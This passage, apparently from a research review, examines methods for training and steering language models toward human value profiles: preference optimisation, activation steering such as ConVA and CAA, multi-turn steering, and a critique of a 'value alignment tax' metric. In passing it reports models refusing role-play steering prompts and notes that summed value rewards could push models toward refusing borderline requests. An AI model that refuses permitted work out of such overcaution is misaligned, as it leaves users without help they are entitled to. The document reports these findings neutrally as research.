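| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Weighted average | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Five values carried over in all three models, but conformity carried over in none, even though its survey ratings had fallen. Nie and colleagues suspected the wording of the descriptions. About three quarters of the conformity descriptions contained words about restraint, such as "follow" or "obey", and only a fifth contained words about action, such as "choose" or "support". When GPT-4o rewrote them in more active language, the gains became positive in all three models, at 2.0% to 3.6%. Rewriting the descriptions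 of self-direction, benevolence and universalism in less active language weakened every gain. For universalism in Qwen3, a gain of 14.6% became a loss of 11.8%. The category labels stayed the same throughout, so what a model learns from "conformity" depends a good deal on how its descriptions are worded.

Descriptions that express more than one value may also weaken the training signal, although Nie and colleagues did not test this. For example, one conformity description says that volunteers should follow an organisation's protocols to give reliable support, which also expresses benevolence. The conformity adapter is trained to rate this description 1 while still giving similar descriptions of helpfulness their usual ratings. The test posts also involve more than one value. Giving less weight to security makes the refusal to lend money look worse, but giving less weight to benevolence makes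 it look better. If the training lowered both, the effects would partly cancel.

Raising values worked less well than lowering them, with average shifts of only 0.6% to 3.6%, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly. In MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that reward players for reaching goals, lowering the achievement value reduced the scores of all three models. Lowering the power value had mixed effects. The survey describes power as legitimate influence and status, whereas the games record power-seeking and the harm it does.

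### Preference pairs

Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained their adapters with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method of preference optimisation that needs no separate reward model. For each value, they paired a piece of advice that strongly expresses it with one that does not. DPO reduces the following loss:

L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the rejected one, π is the probability the model in training gives a response, and π₀ is the probability the original model gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β scales the comparison. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Features that the two responses share have little effect on training, so if both express benevolence equally, the model learns almost nothing about benevolence from the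 pair.

To test the adapters, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had a judge model rate the values in each reply, then compared their order with the order in the person's profile. The average rank correlation was 0.13 for the untrained model, 0.38 with the adapters, and 0.52 when the prompt also named the target values. Matches were poorest for people who put self-enhancement first, which Poole and Jahanbakhsh attribute to the model's existing tendency towards caution and concern for others. Human raters assessed only the version that used prompts without adapters, and their ratings of the target values rose by just 0.19 points on a six-point scale. The evidence for the larger gains from the adapters therefore comes only from the judge model.

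In the survey experiments, by contrast, DPO barely worked. Its average probability gain ranged from −3.6% to 1.1%, well below the gain from fine-tuning on ratings. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained on pairs of full pieces of advice and tested on advice, while Nie and colleagues trained on pairs of opposing survey statements and tested on moral verdicts. DPO may therefore need training pairs that resemble the behaviour a developer wants to change.

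Reinforcement learning may work better than fine-tuning for training models to adopt a requested perspective. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025), it consistently beat both fine-tuning and prompting. The study used verifiable rewards, meaning that an automatic check decides whether an answer earns a reward.

### Value shifts without a target

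Models also acquire values from training that doesn't target values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four Llama and Qwen models through ordinary post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on general text into an assistant. At regular intervals, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral.

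Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the 3B Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, instead raised its probability of giving a supportive answer by 0.15. Neither dataset was built to teach values, but each shift matched the most common stance in the training data. Of the relevant examples, 72% in WildChat were neutral and 67% in Alpaca were supportive.

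Preference optimisation on two popular datasets usually changed models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected responses in these datasets mostly took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. Training on such data mainly changes a model's style and largely preserves its existing stances. Some of their results show more than the "minimal" drift they describe. On climate change, support rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO, a relative of DPO.

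To test whether the data or the method was responsible, Bhatia and colleagues generated pairs of responses that took opposite sides. When the preferred responses supported immigration, DPO raised the 3B Llama model's support by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. DPO was less effective when the model had rarely taken the preferred side before. They attribute PPO's result to its penalty for moving away from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. BaseAlign also uses PPO and did change its model, so PPO can shift values under other conditions.

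These results cannot be converted into Schwartz profiles, because different values can lead a model to the same position. A model might support immigration out of concern for all people, which is universalism, or because newcomers help the economy, which could point to security or achievement. The experiments show that a developer who trains towards a value target starts from a model that already has leanings, and that supervised fine-tuning data is probably a major source of them.

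### What overlap does to a distance objective

Tzeng and Dignum note that researchers have no agreed way to model values that depend on one another. BaseAlign simply adds the distances for the ten categories. None of these studies tested how overlap between categories affects that sum, so the effects described here are inferred from the formula.

Summing distances across value categories can count the same content several times. Yao and colleagues give the example of a user who fakes injuries for insurance money and wants new ideas. Before training, the model suggested tripping over a loose brick, and the evaluator scored the answer at about −0.98 or lower for security, conformity and benevolence. After training, the model refused, and all three scores rose above +0.99. With a target of +1 for each, this one change reduced the total distance by almost 6, while a complete reversal in a single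 category can reduce it by only 2.

The sum gives the same reward to three separate merits as to one merit that three categories share. Refusing to help with fraud earns credit in three categories because fraud harms safety, breaks rules and hurts people. A defender of the sum could argue that the refusal deserves all three credits, but its weight, three times that of achievement, results from how Schwartz's scheme divides up the content rather than from a deliberate choice. That weight could also push a model towards refusing borderline requests.

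The overlap also varies by topic. When a user asked how to poison a cat, the trained model recommended humane traps. That answer scored about +0.99 on conformity, benevolence and universalism, but only +0.21 on security.

Data from Ye and colleagues suggest that some overlap is common in models. Across their test subjects, the risk-taking factor had a correlation of −0.78 with security and −0.72 with conformity. Given correlations this strong, security and conformity must also correlate positively with each other, at about 0.12 or higher. Their correlation would be about 0.56 if risk-taking were all that they had in common.

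A simple model shows what this does to training. Suppose the security and conformity scores of a response both depend partly on shared content c, such as respect for safety rules, and partly on content of their own, a and b:

security = w × c + (1 − w) × a

conformity = w × c + (1 − w) × b

All three kinds of content run from −1 to +1, and w is the share that the categories have in common. If w is 0.75 and both targets are +1, an error of 0.4 in the shared content adds 0.3 to each category's distance, or 0.6 in total. If the shared content counted only once, the same error would add 0.3 in total.

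Suppose a developer wants high security without conformity and sets the targets at +1 and −1. The content that the two values share cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other, so the scores can differ by at most 2 × (1 − w), or 0.5. The targets are 2 apart, so the sum of absolute differences between scores and targets cannot fall below 1.5. The model can reach this minimum with +0.25 for security and −0.25 for conformity, but also with +1 and +0.5, which means supporting the value that the developer wanted it to oppose. Squaring the differences would favour the first pair of scores, but would not make the targets reachable.

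Targets taken from surveys can also have this problem. The British profile has 0.44 for security and −0.24 for its neighbour, power. If those two categories shared three quarters of their content, no single response could produce a gap of 0.68. People can have such profiles because they rate each value from separate descriptions, whereas a single response has to express or avoid both values in the same words.

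Yao and colleagues reduced the overlap between categories slightly by excluding self-respect, meaning in life and inner harmony from their labelling as "mixed" items, but whole categories still overlap. One possible remedy comes from research on rubrics, which are checklists for scoring a model's answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria during training so that a model cannot rely on any one of them, and it removes criteria with similar content as a block. If each of three overlapping criteria has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed 12.5% of the time when chosen independently and 50% of the time when removed as a block. Applied to values, removing security and conformity together would also remove the content they share, which would stay in the reward through conformity if only security were removed. However, this would treat the two categories as more alike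 than they are.

Another weakness of sums is that a response can make up for failing an important criterion by meeting several easy ones. To address this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria so that a response gets credit only if it meets all of them. Kang and colleagues' minimum rule works similarly, and it does not count shared content twice. If conformity and security have the same score in a profile, adding the second label leaves the minimum unchanged. But a single doubtful label can decide the result, as it did for the argument about going to church.

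## How can a model's values be steered while it runs?

A model trained towards one value profile cannot suit every user who asks it for advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh sampled 10,000 opening requests from WildChat and found that a quarter of the requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. Steering changes only the model's prompt or its internal activations, so a developer can choose a new target for each user or question.

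### Steering with a prompt

The simplest method is to describe a person who holds the value, as Rozen and colleagues did with their value anchors. Kim and colleagues also varied how strongly the person holds or rejects the value. In their prompt, they define a value and tell the model that it is a person who strongly values it (+2), slightly values it (+1), slightly rejects it (−1) or strongly rejects it (−2).

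A second kind of prompt describes the user's values indirectly, without naming any value. It contains three short texts that the user has supposedly written or agreed with, and an instruction to infer the user's values from them and answer accordingly. Kim and colleagues took these texts from their Value Intensity Database. One text for strong benevolence is about rescuing people from concentration camps, and one for strong opposition to benevolence is about not helping an old lady up.

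They tested both prompts on ten models with 500 questions, 100 from each of five existing collections. The 32 target values were Schwartz's ten categories, face, humility, six moral foundations, seven duties and seven kinds of rights. The result for each answer is its steering gain, which is the score of the steered answer minus the score of the model's ordinary answer, on their ranking-based scale from −10 to 10. The models fell into three rough groups:

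| Response to steering | Models |
|---|---|
| Weak | Phi-4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Moderate | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-3.1-Small |
| Strong | Grok-4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4-32B |

With example texts, the models ranked in the same order, but the extremes were smaller. Gemma-3-27B was both a tested model and the judge, so it scored its own answers, although Kim and colleagues found only modest differences with other judges.

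The models differed most clearly when the prompt told them to reject a value. In one scenario, the model was asked to play a person who strongly rejects valuing the well-being of people close to them, and to choose between giving to charity and keeping a luxury. Grok-4 and Gemini kept the luxury, Phi-4 suggested splitting the money, and Claude declined to play the role. Across the whole test, models refused more often as the target attitude toward a value became more negative. Claude refused unusually often on benevolence and universalism, while Phi-4's refusal rates were among the lowest. A model can therefore resist steering by refusing or by giving a balanced answer.

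The charity question is also a poor test of benevolence as Schwartz defines it. Charities mostly help strangers, and caring about strangers is closer to universalism. Someone who cares nothing for family and friends could still donate. Qwen3-32B chose to donate, oddly reasoning that donating would go against the interests of the people it was supposed to reject. Keeping the luxury could express hedonism as easily as a rejection of benevolence.

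Some values moved more easily than others. Conformity hardly moved in either direction. Hedonism and most of the rights could be raised by prompting but were hard to lower. Many other values moved both ways. Security moved mainly downwards because the models' ordinary answers already supported it strongly. If an ordinary answer scores 7, steering can raise it by at most 3 points but lower it by up to 17, so a small gain on such a value does not mean that the model failed to follow the prompt.

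The gains were about the same whether or not a question was closely related to the target value. Kim and colleagues suggest that models invent reasons that fit the value even when the question has little to do with it. Prompts therefore have a consistent effect across questions, but a user who cares about security may not want every answer to mention it.

A persona prompt may also change what a model says about its values without making its actions match. *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory* (Lekkerkerker, 2026) tested this on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights. The prompts rated each of six moral foundations as high or low, which gives 64 possible profiles. In each of 616 scenarios, the model first said how far it agreed with one of Schwartz's value items and then chose an action. Only 13 of the 64 profiles reduced the number of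 contradictions between stated values and actions in Llama 3.2-1B, and 16 did in Gemma 2-2B. In Qwen 2.5-3B, which contradicted itself in 480 of the 616 scenarios without a profile, 45 profiles reduced the number. The test measures whether actions matched stated values, not whether the models followed the profile, and larger models may respond better.

### ConVA: finding a value inside the model

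*Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ConVA. It looks for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a value, then shifts the activations along that direction.

The first step is to collect texts for and against the value. When Jin and colleagues simply asked GPT-4o for texts that support or oppose security, the supporting texts were often about digital or financial security, while the opposing texts were about other subjects. Of the 25 most frequent words in the supporting texts, 22 were not among the 25 most frequent in the opposing texts. A steering direction based on these texts would partly represent computers and money.

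They therefore had GPT-4o write the texts in pairs. It wrote 100 varied texts in which someone acts on the value, then rewrote each one so that the person does the opposite, keeping the situation, pronouns and sentence structure as similar as possible. The number of frequent words that appeared in only one of the two sets fell from 22 to 8, and most of the remaining words were about the value itself, such as "safe" and "unpredictability". Directions based on the matched pairs also steered the model more successfully.

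Next, the model reads all the texts, and a simple classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations at each layer. For an activation e, the classifier calculates a score s and turns it into a probability that the text supports the value:

s = w · e + b

P = 1 / (1 + e^−s)

In the second formula, e is the mathematical constant. The weights w point in the direction in which the score rises fastest. Jin and colleagues scale this direction to length 1 and call it the value vector. For FULCRA, "value vector" instead means a list of scores for a text.

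ConVA pushes only when two conditions hold. A separate value detector, the gate, must judge that the user's question concerns the target value, and the classifier's probability must be below a chosen threshold. The size of the push is then the smallest that reaches the threshold:

ε = (s₀ − s) / |w|

Here s₀ is the score at the threshold and |w| is the length of w. Suppose the threshold is 90%, or a score of about 2.2. If the current score is −1 and |w| is 2, the push is 3.2 / 2 = 1.6. An activation that already scores above 2.2 gets no push. The method repeats this at every layer where the classifier is more than 90% accurate, except the last five, because changes there tended to garble the text.

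The gate must identify which values a question concerns, as an annotator would. It is a detector from a competition on labelling arguments, and its thresholds ranged from 0.007 for hedonism to 0.6 for achievement. The detector seldom gives hedonism a high score, possibly because hedonism labels are rare in the Touché arguments.

### How well ConVA worked

Jin and colleagues tested each of Schwartz's ten categories with 100 questions that set the value against something else. One question for achievement was whether to attend networking events if that meant missing family gatherings. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gave priority to the target value. On Llama-2-7b-chat, ConVA's success rate averaged 29.6% higher, in relative terms, than the strongest alternative's, and at least 97% of its answers for each value were fluent.

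Three people also judged 100 answers from each of three methods. The prompt defined the value and described the model as having a high level of it. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a fixed multiple of an average difference in activations, much as Yu and colleagues did with moral foundations. The ranges show the spread across the three judges.

| Method | Answers that expressed the target value | Fluent answers |
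|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 30–43% | 99–100% |
| CAA | 47–52% | 85–86% |
| ConVA | 79–87% | 99–100% |

The model needed the gate to keep its general abilities. On four subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the model scored 47.6% without steering and 45.5% with ConVA. When Jin and colleagues removed the gate, it scored only 27.2%, little better than guessing among four options.

ConVA also worked about as well when the prompt told the model to act as someone who violates the target value. Like the other methods, it was less successful with the value of power. On Qwen2.5-14B, using only 80% of the example text pairs reduced success for achievement and power by about 13% to 40%, but made little difference for hedonism and stimulation.

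Finding one value vector took less than 20 minutes on a consumer graphics card, while fine-tuning a model for one value took up to ten hours on a more powerful chip. But unlike prompting, ConVA needs access to the model's activations, which outside users of closed models such as Claude and GPT-4.1 do not have.

### Why VALUEFLOW found little effect from activation steering

Kim and colleagues found steering much less effective. They used an existing method called persona vectors to build directions from Schwartz's definitions, added them to the activations of Qwen3-32B at strengths from −10 to +10, and recorded the largest effect in each direction. Some values moved, but overall control was limited. A small added network that fed value embeddings into the model also had weak effects.

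Model size probably does not explain the difference. ConVA's main results come from a 7-billion-weight model released in 2023, but Jin and colleagues also report gains over the best alternative on newer models, including the 32- and 72-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5. Kim and colleagues tested activation steering on only one model, so something particular to Qwen3-32B could still have affected their results.

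A more likely cause is how each method chooses the steering strength. Persona vectors use one strength for every question, whereas ConVA calculates a new push for each activation. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that activation steering is highly sensitive to strength, and that one fixed setting often works poorly across varied inputs. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), the effect also varies with the concept, the prompt's wording, the source texts and the layer. ConVA controls several of these through its matched texts and its choice of layers.

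The two projects also measured different things. ConVA's judge gives a yes or no, and an answer that lists the pros and cons of both options should count as a failure. A modest push that makes the model take a side therefore turns a failure into a success, but it might add only a few points on VALUEFLOW's 20-point scale. Kim and colleagues also tried to weaken values, while ConVA was tested only on strengthening them.

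The simple persona prompt used for comparison worked less than half the time on Llama-2-7b-chat, but similar prompts produced large shifts in several of VALUEFLOW's newer models. Activation steering may look strong in one project and weak in the other partly because newer models follow prompts better. Neither project ran the other's method on its own questions, so we don't know how much this matters relative to other causes.

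### Steering towards several values

Kim and colleagues also put several target values in one prompt. When two values were similar, such as self-direction and stimulation, their effects roughly added up. When the prompt asked for one strongly and the other slightly, the answers moved further towards the first, and swapping the strengths reversed this.

When the prompt told models to reject two opposed values, such as conformity and hedonism, often only one score fell sharply, while the other fell a little or even rose. We would expect this from Schwartz's value circle, because an answer that defies social expectations can easily look like one that favours pleasure.

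When the prompt covered five values, it asked the model to express one strongly and two slightly, and to reject one slightly and one strongly. The strong positive target largely determined the result. Values the model was told to reject mostly moved towards neutral instead of becoming negative. When the prompt asked for strong universalism and strong rejection of benevolence, benevolence ended near neutral, presumably because it is hard to express concern for everyone without some concern for the people one knows. Conformity sometimes fell under a strong universalism target even though the prompt asked for slightly more of it.

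In one of these profiles, pleasure was strongly valued, achievement and power were slightly valued, and independence and excitement were rejected. Kim and colleagues print six models' answers to the charity question under this profile, and all six chose to keep the luxury, mostly for pleasure. A prompt that specified only hedonism could have produced the same answers.

Even so, a full profile can help predict opinions. Kim and colleagues estimated value profiles for 22 demographic groups from a small part of an American opinion dataset, then asked three models to predict each group's most common answers to other questions. Prompts based on the profiles raised average accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points over prompts that only named the group. With Qwen3-32B, average accuracy rose from 56.6% to 59.1%.

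For advice, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that a prompt with only the two values most relevant to the question and the user matched the user's priorities better than one describing all 19. Their prompt also listed up to two relevant values that the user cared little about, and removing this list made the match worse. When they steered activations instead, using more than two value vectors tended to weaken each one and made the text less coherent.

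To avoid mixing values in one answer, *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) ranks 31 values by relevance to the question, writes a separate answer for each of the top six, and has another model combine them. It sets the steering strength for each answer using ConVA's method. On health questions, when Llama-2-7B combined the answers, the results covered 36% of the relevant values, compared with 23% for a method based on persona prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B, the persona prompts did better, at 44% against 37%. The list includes both fairness and justice, and the ranking doesn't prevent such similar values from taking two of the six places.

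### Steering a value through its neighbours or parts

Overlap between values can also be useful, because a prompt can steer a value without naming it. Kim and colleagues steered face through power and security, humility through conformity and benevolence, and two broad categories through their narrower parts. The table gives the average scores on ValueNet questions.

| Value | Steered through | Rejected directly | Rejected through the pair | Supported directly | Supported through the pair |
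|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Power and security | 5.1 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Humility | Conformity and benevolence | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Benevolence | Caring and dependability | −3.3 | −3.7 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Conformity | Following rules and interpersonal conformity | 4.7 | −1.7 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Steering power and security together gave face a range of 3.7 points between rejection and support, compared with 2.5 for steering face directly. The pair therefore controlled face at least as well as its own definition did, which fits its place between them. Humility, however, responded less to its neighbours than to its own definition. A stricter test for face would also steer two values that are not next to it, to see whether they move it just as much.

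The largest difference was for conformity. Models told to reject conformity directly still scored 4.7, but those told to reject its two narrower parts scored −1.7. Its apparent resistance to steering therefore depends partly on how the prompt describes it. Nie and colleagues similarly found that, in training, more active descriptions of conformity carried over better to behaviour.

### Whose values prevail in a conversation?

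Most of these tests score a single answer, but in a conversation the user may push the model towards a value the developer didn't choose. Liscio and colleagues studied this with ten scenarios, five that set self-direction against security and five that set universalism against power. In one, the user wonders whether to leave a stable job for more independent work. In another, the user is deciding whether to share useful information with other teams or keep it to give their own team an advantage.

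Three models took the role of assistant: Qwen3-14B and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion weights. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, played the user for ten turns. Sometimes nobody pushed a value, and sometimes only the user did. In the remaining conditions, the researchers steered the assistant towards the user's value or towards the opposite one, using four methods:

- **System prompt:** a standing instruction to favour the target value.
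- **Adaptive system prompt:** the same instruction, plus a reminder whenever a judge model notices the assistant drifting away from the value.
- **CAA:** a push of fixed strength along the difference between the average activations for the two opposed values.
- **Soft CAA:** the same push, but weaker when the activations already point towards the target.

Liscio and colleagues measured the assistant's values from its activations. They trained a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into scores for Schwartz's ten categories, on ValueNet, the Touché arguments and FULCRA. At each turn t, they subtracted the standardised score for one value from the score for its opposite:

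Aₜ = zₐ − zᵦ

Value a is the one the models favour by default, so a positive result means the assistant leans towards its usual preference. The probe scored each conversation in a second pass without steering, so the steering could not directly change the score.

Without any pressure, all three models favoured self-direction over security and, less strongly, universalism over power. When only the user pushed for a value, the assistant tended to follow. Steering the assistant in the same direction as the user added little, except when the researchers steered the larger Llama with prompts.

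In the main test, the user and the developer's steering pushed the model towards opposing values. In 39 of the 48 cases (three models, two pairs of values, two directions and four methods), the average favoured the model's default value. Whether the user or the steering was pushing towards that default made no systematic difference.

But that count can understate the effect of steering. If a push towards security cut the model's average lean towards self-direction from 1.0 to 0.1, the case would still count as a win for self-direction because the average would still be positive.

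### Effects that fade and text that breaks down

Averages can also hide large changes during a conversation. When a system prompt told Qwen3-14B to favour self-direction and the user pushed for security, the difference between the two scores was 2.10 in the first turn but 0.1 to 0.4 from the second turn onwards. In a single-turn test, steering Qwen would have looked clearly successful. Part of the drop would probably have happened anyway, since Qwen's lean towards self-direction also weakened without steering. The difference fell more slowly for the larger Llama, from 1.13 to 0.40, and held steady for the smaller one.

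The assistant sometimes returned to its default values even when the user supported the system prompt. With the smaller Llama, the system prompt and the user both pushed for power. The assistant moved that way at first, but by the seventh turn it was leaning towards universalism again. Adding reminders kept it leaning towards power, but for self-direction and security, reminders were no better than a plain system prompt.

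Kim and colleagues observed slower fading over 100 turns. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B a strong positive or negative target for benevolence in the first turn and never repeated it. Both kinds of target gradually lost their effect, and the negative ones faded slightly faster.

Activation steering drifted back less, but in some directions it made the assistant repeat itself until it reached the length limit. A judge model rated the coherence of every response from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings for CAA. The ranges cover both users who pushed in the same direction as the steering and users who pushed against it.

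| CAA steers towards | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 86–88 | 90–91 | 93 |
| Security | 22–25 | 28–29 | 78–79 |
| Universalism | 82–86 | 23–25 | 63–68 |
| Power | 55–61 | 85–88 | 87–92 |
| No steering | 84 | 93 | 93 |

Both Llama models did worse when CAA pushed them towards universalism, which they already favoured, so pushing a model against its default does not fully explain the breakdown. Soft CAA usually only delayed the breakdown. Activation steering may also look more stable than it is, since an assistant that keeps repeating the same words will have nearly constant value scores.

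The usable range of strengths was narrow. When CAA and the user both pushed the smaller Llama towards security, coherence was 90.3 at a strength of 3, 28.5 at 4 and 11.6 at 5. Raising the strength from 4 to 5 hardly changed the value scores. ConVA's smaller, calculated pushes might avoid this loss of coherence, but Liscio and colleagues did not include ConVA, and ConVA's high fluency figures come from single answers.

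The probe adds some uncertainty to all the value results. It ranked texts only weakly on the value of power, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.30. Its training data also gave the same positive label to ValueNet texts that support a value and Touché arguments that only involve one, so the security score could rise even when the assistant argues against security. Liscio and colleagues did not check the scores against human judgements of the conversations. Real users may also push harder, or less consistently, than a model playing a user.

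## Does changing one value change others?

Nie and colleagues trained models to rate one value lower without changing their ratings of the others, but the other ratings changed too. Chen and Shen tried to measure such spillover across all ten of Schwartz's categories with a measure they call the value alignment tax.

### Gain, spillover and tax

The 29,568 actions come from 264 scenes, two for each combination of 12 countries and 11 topics. Half of the actions express a value item and half suppress one. About 30% of the scenes are set aside for testing. The model responds to the test actions before and after an intervention, and its responses are converted into a score from −1 to 1 for each category.

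Gain is the change in the target value's average score. If security rises from 0.30 to 0.50, the gain is 0.20. Spillover per unit of gain, which Chen and Shen call gain-normalised deviation, compares the change in another value w with the gain:

spillover(w) = (average change in w) / |gain|

If conformity rises by 0.05 in the same test, its spillover is 0.25. The ratio is unstable when the gain is small. With a gain of 0.01, the same rise in conformity would give a spillover of 5.

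The tax uses correlations instead of averages. For each pair of values, Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation between the two values' changes across the test samples. The correlation is high if both values rise most in the same samples. The table shows how far the two measures can differ, using invented changes in four scenes after an intervention on security.

| Value | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 | Scene 4 | Average change | Spillover | Correlation with security |
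|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security (target) | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.40 | +0.25 | – | – |
| Conformity | −0.15 | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tradition | +0.19 | +0.23 | +0.18 | +0.20 | +0.20 | 0.8 | 0 |

Conformity does not change on average, but its correlation with security adds the maximum that any pair can add to the tax. Tradition rises almost as much as security, but the correlation between those two adds nothing to the tax.

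The tax on a single value u combines its correlations R with every value w. The system-level tax combines the taxes on all ten values:

tax(u) = √( Σ R(u,w)² )

system-level tax = √( Σ tax(u)² ) / √10

Suppose changes in security correlate at 0.3 with changes in conformity, at −0.4 with changes in stimulation and at 0 with changes in the other values. Security's tax, which leaves out its correlation with itself, is √(0.3² + (−0.4)²), or 0.5. Squaring removes the signs, so you can't tell from the tax whether two values rise together or one rises as the other falls.

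### What the study found

Chen and Shen tested four models with prompts that defined the target value and gave two, four or eight examples of decisions favouring or rejecting it. They tried to strengthen the value of security and to suppress power, hedonism and stimulation. In the table, a positive gain means the value changed in the intended direction, and each range covers the results for prompts with two, four and eight examples.

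| Model | Gain: security | Gain: power | Gain: hedonism | Gain: stimulation | System-level tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.06 to 0.11 | 0.34 to 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.09 to 0.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.07 to 0.14 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.06 | −0.18 to −0.11 | 0.12 to 0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.20 to 0.24 | 0.22 to 0.26 | 0.65 to 0.83 | 0.32 to 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.13 |
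| Qwen3-4B | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.39 to 0.45 | 0.50 to 0.56 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The prompts worked very unevenly, and those meant to suppress stimulation in GPT-4o-mini strengthened it. Chen and Shen mainly conclude that similar gains can come with different taxes. For example, prompts for security produced a gain of 0.14 in both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen, but the tax was 0.13 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.11 in Qwen. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty, as the tax had a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.02 when Chen and Shen recalculated it on random subsets of the scenes.

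The tax also hardly depended on the gain. It was 0.13 when Gemini's hedonism changed by 0.83 and 0.14 when GPT-4o-mini's changed by only 0.02.

With Qwen, Chen and Shen also compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO, the preference optimisation method that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used. They tested the model at several points during training, and the table shows the averages, except for fine-tuning on hedonism, which has only one usable result.

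| Target | Gain, fine-tuning | Gain, DPO | Tax, fine-tuning | Tax, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power (suppress) | −0.011 | 0.093 | 0.118 | 0.135 |
| Stimulation (suppress) | 0.253 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.111 |
| Hedonism (suppress) | 0.069 | 0.091 | 0.122 | 0.121 |
| Security (strengthen) | −0.118 | −0.148 | 0.101 | 0.121 |

When the target was power, DPO reached a gain of 0.125. Fine-tuning never got above 0.029, and at four of the six points it had made power stronger. Fine-tuning had the higher gain for stimulation but not for power, although Chen and Shen write in their discussion of power that it "attains higher gain". Both methods weakened security, which they were supposed to strengthen.

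The study reports how strongly the changes in different categories correlated, but not how far each untargeted category rose or fell on average. None of the published tables shows how much untargeted categories changed per unit of gain in the targeted one.

### What the tax scores mean

The reported scores cannot come from the printed formula. Every category correlates perfectly with itself, so the ten entries on the diagonal of the correlation matrix add 10 to the sum of squares. The system-level tax is therefore at least √10 / √10 = 1, but the reported scores are all between 0.09 and 0.16.

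Chen and Shen leave the diagonal out of their correlation charts and probably left it out of the calculation too, but that does not fully explain the scores. In another chart, for GPT with eight examples, the axis for single-value taxes runs from about 0.25 to 0.55. The formula makes the system-level tax a kind of average of these, so it should fall in the same range, but the table gives 0.12 to 0.14. Dividing by 10 instead of √10 would reconcile the two, since ten single-value taxes of 0.40 would then give a system-level tax of 0.126. If Chen and Shen did divide by 10, the typical correlation between two categories is about 0.1 to 0.16, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 if they only dropped the diagonal. Their released code should show which calculation they used.

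The scores also need a baseline, because unrelated changes will correlate slightly by chance. The paper does not report how many samples each correlation uses, but at 112 actions per scene, the 9,002 test actions come from about 80 scenes. If each scene is one sample, the typical chance correlation is 1/√79, or about 0.11. The system-level tax would then be about 0.11 even if no two values were connected, and would usually fall between 0.085 and 0.13. In the prompting tests, DeepSeek and Qwen both average 0.11, Gemini 0.12 and GPT-4o-mini 0.135, so only GPT-4o-mini is above the range expected by chance.

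If each scene supplied two samples, one from the expressing actions and one from the suppressing actions, the chance level would be lower, about 0.075, and all the reported scores would be above it. But an intervention that simply made a model agree more would then raise every category in one set of samples and lower every category in the other, so all ten categories would correlate without any change in the model's values.

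Chen and Shen also use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all the taxes are equal, to measure how unevenly the tax is spread over the ten values. They interpret scores of 0.07 to 0.16 as a sign that some values account for more of the tax than others. Random correlations would also give a coefficient of about 0.11 to 0.13, regardless of the number of samples. The average over the 48 prompting results is 0.12, within that range.

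Their robustness checks do not settle this. They resampled the scenes, used a second type of rank correlation and compared the 56 items with the ten categories, but they report no test without an intervention. The closest is a check on DPO with three other settings of β, which scales the comparison between responses. The average gain was only about 0.015, while the tax stayed at 0.127 to 0.135. Since the tax remained when the target value barely changed, it may be mostly background variation that would appear without any intervention.

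As one baseline, researchers could shuffle each category's changes among the scenes, which breaks any real connection between categories, and recalculate the tax. As another, they could replace the steering prompt with a neutral one of the same length to see how much the scores move together when the prompt targets no value.

### Does the tax recover the value circle?

Chen and Shen argue that changing one value changes others, because the values with the highest taxes tend to be close together on the value circle. Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on the circle, often had the highest taxes. Chen and Shen call such values "coordination hubs".

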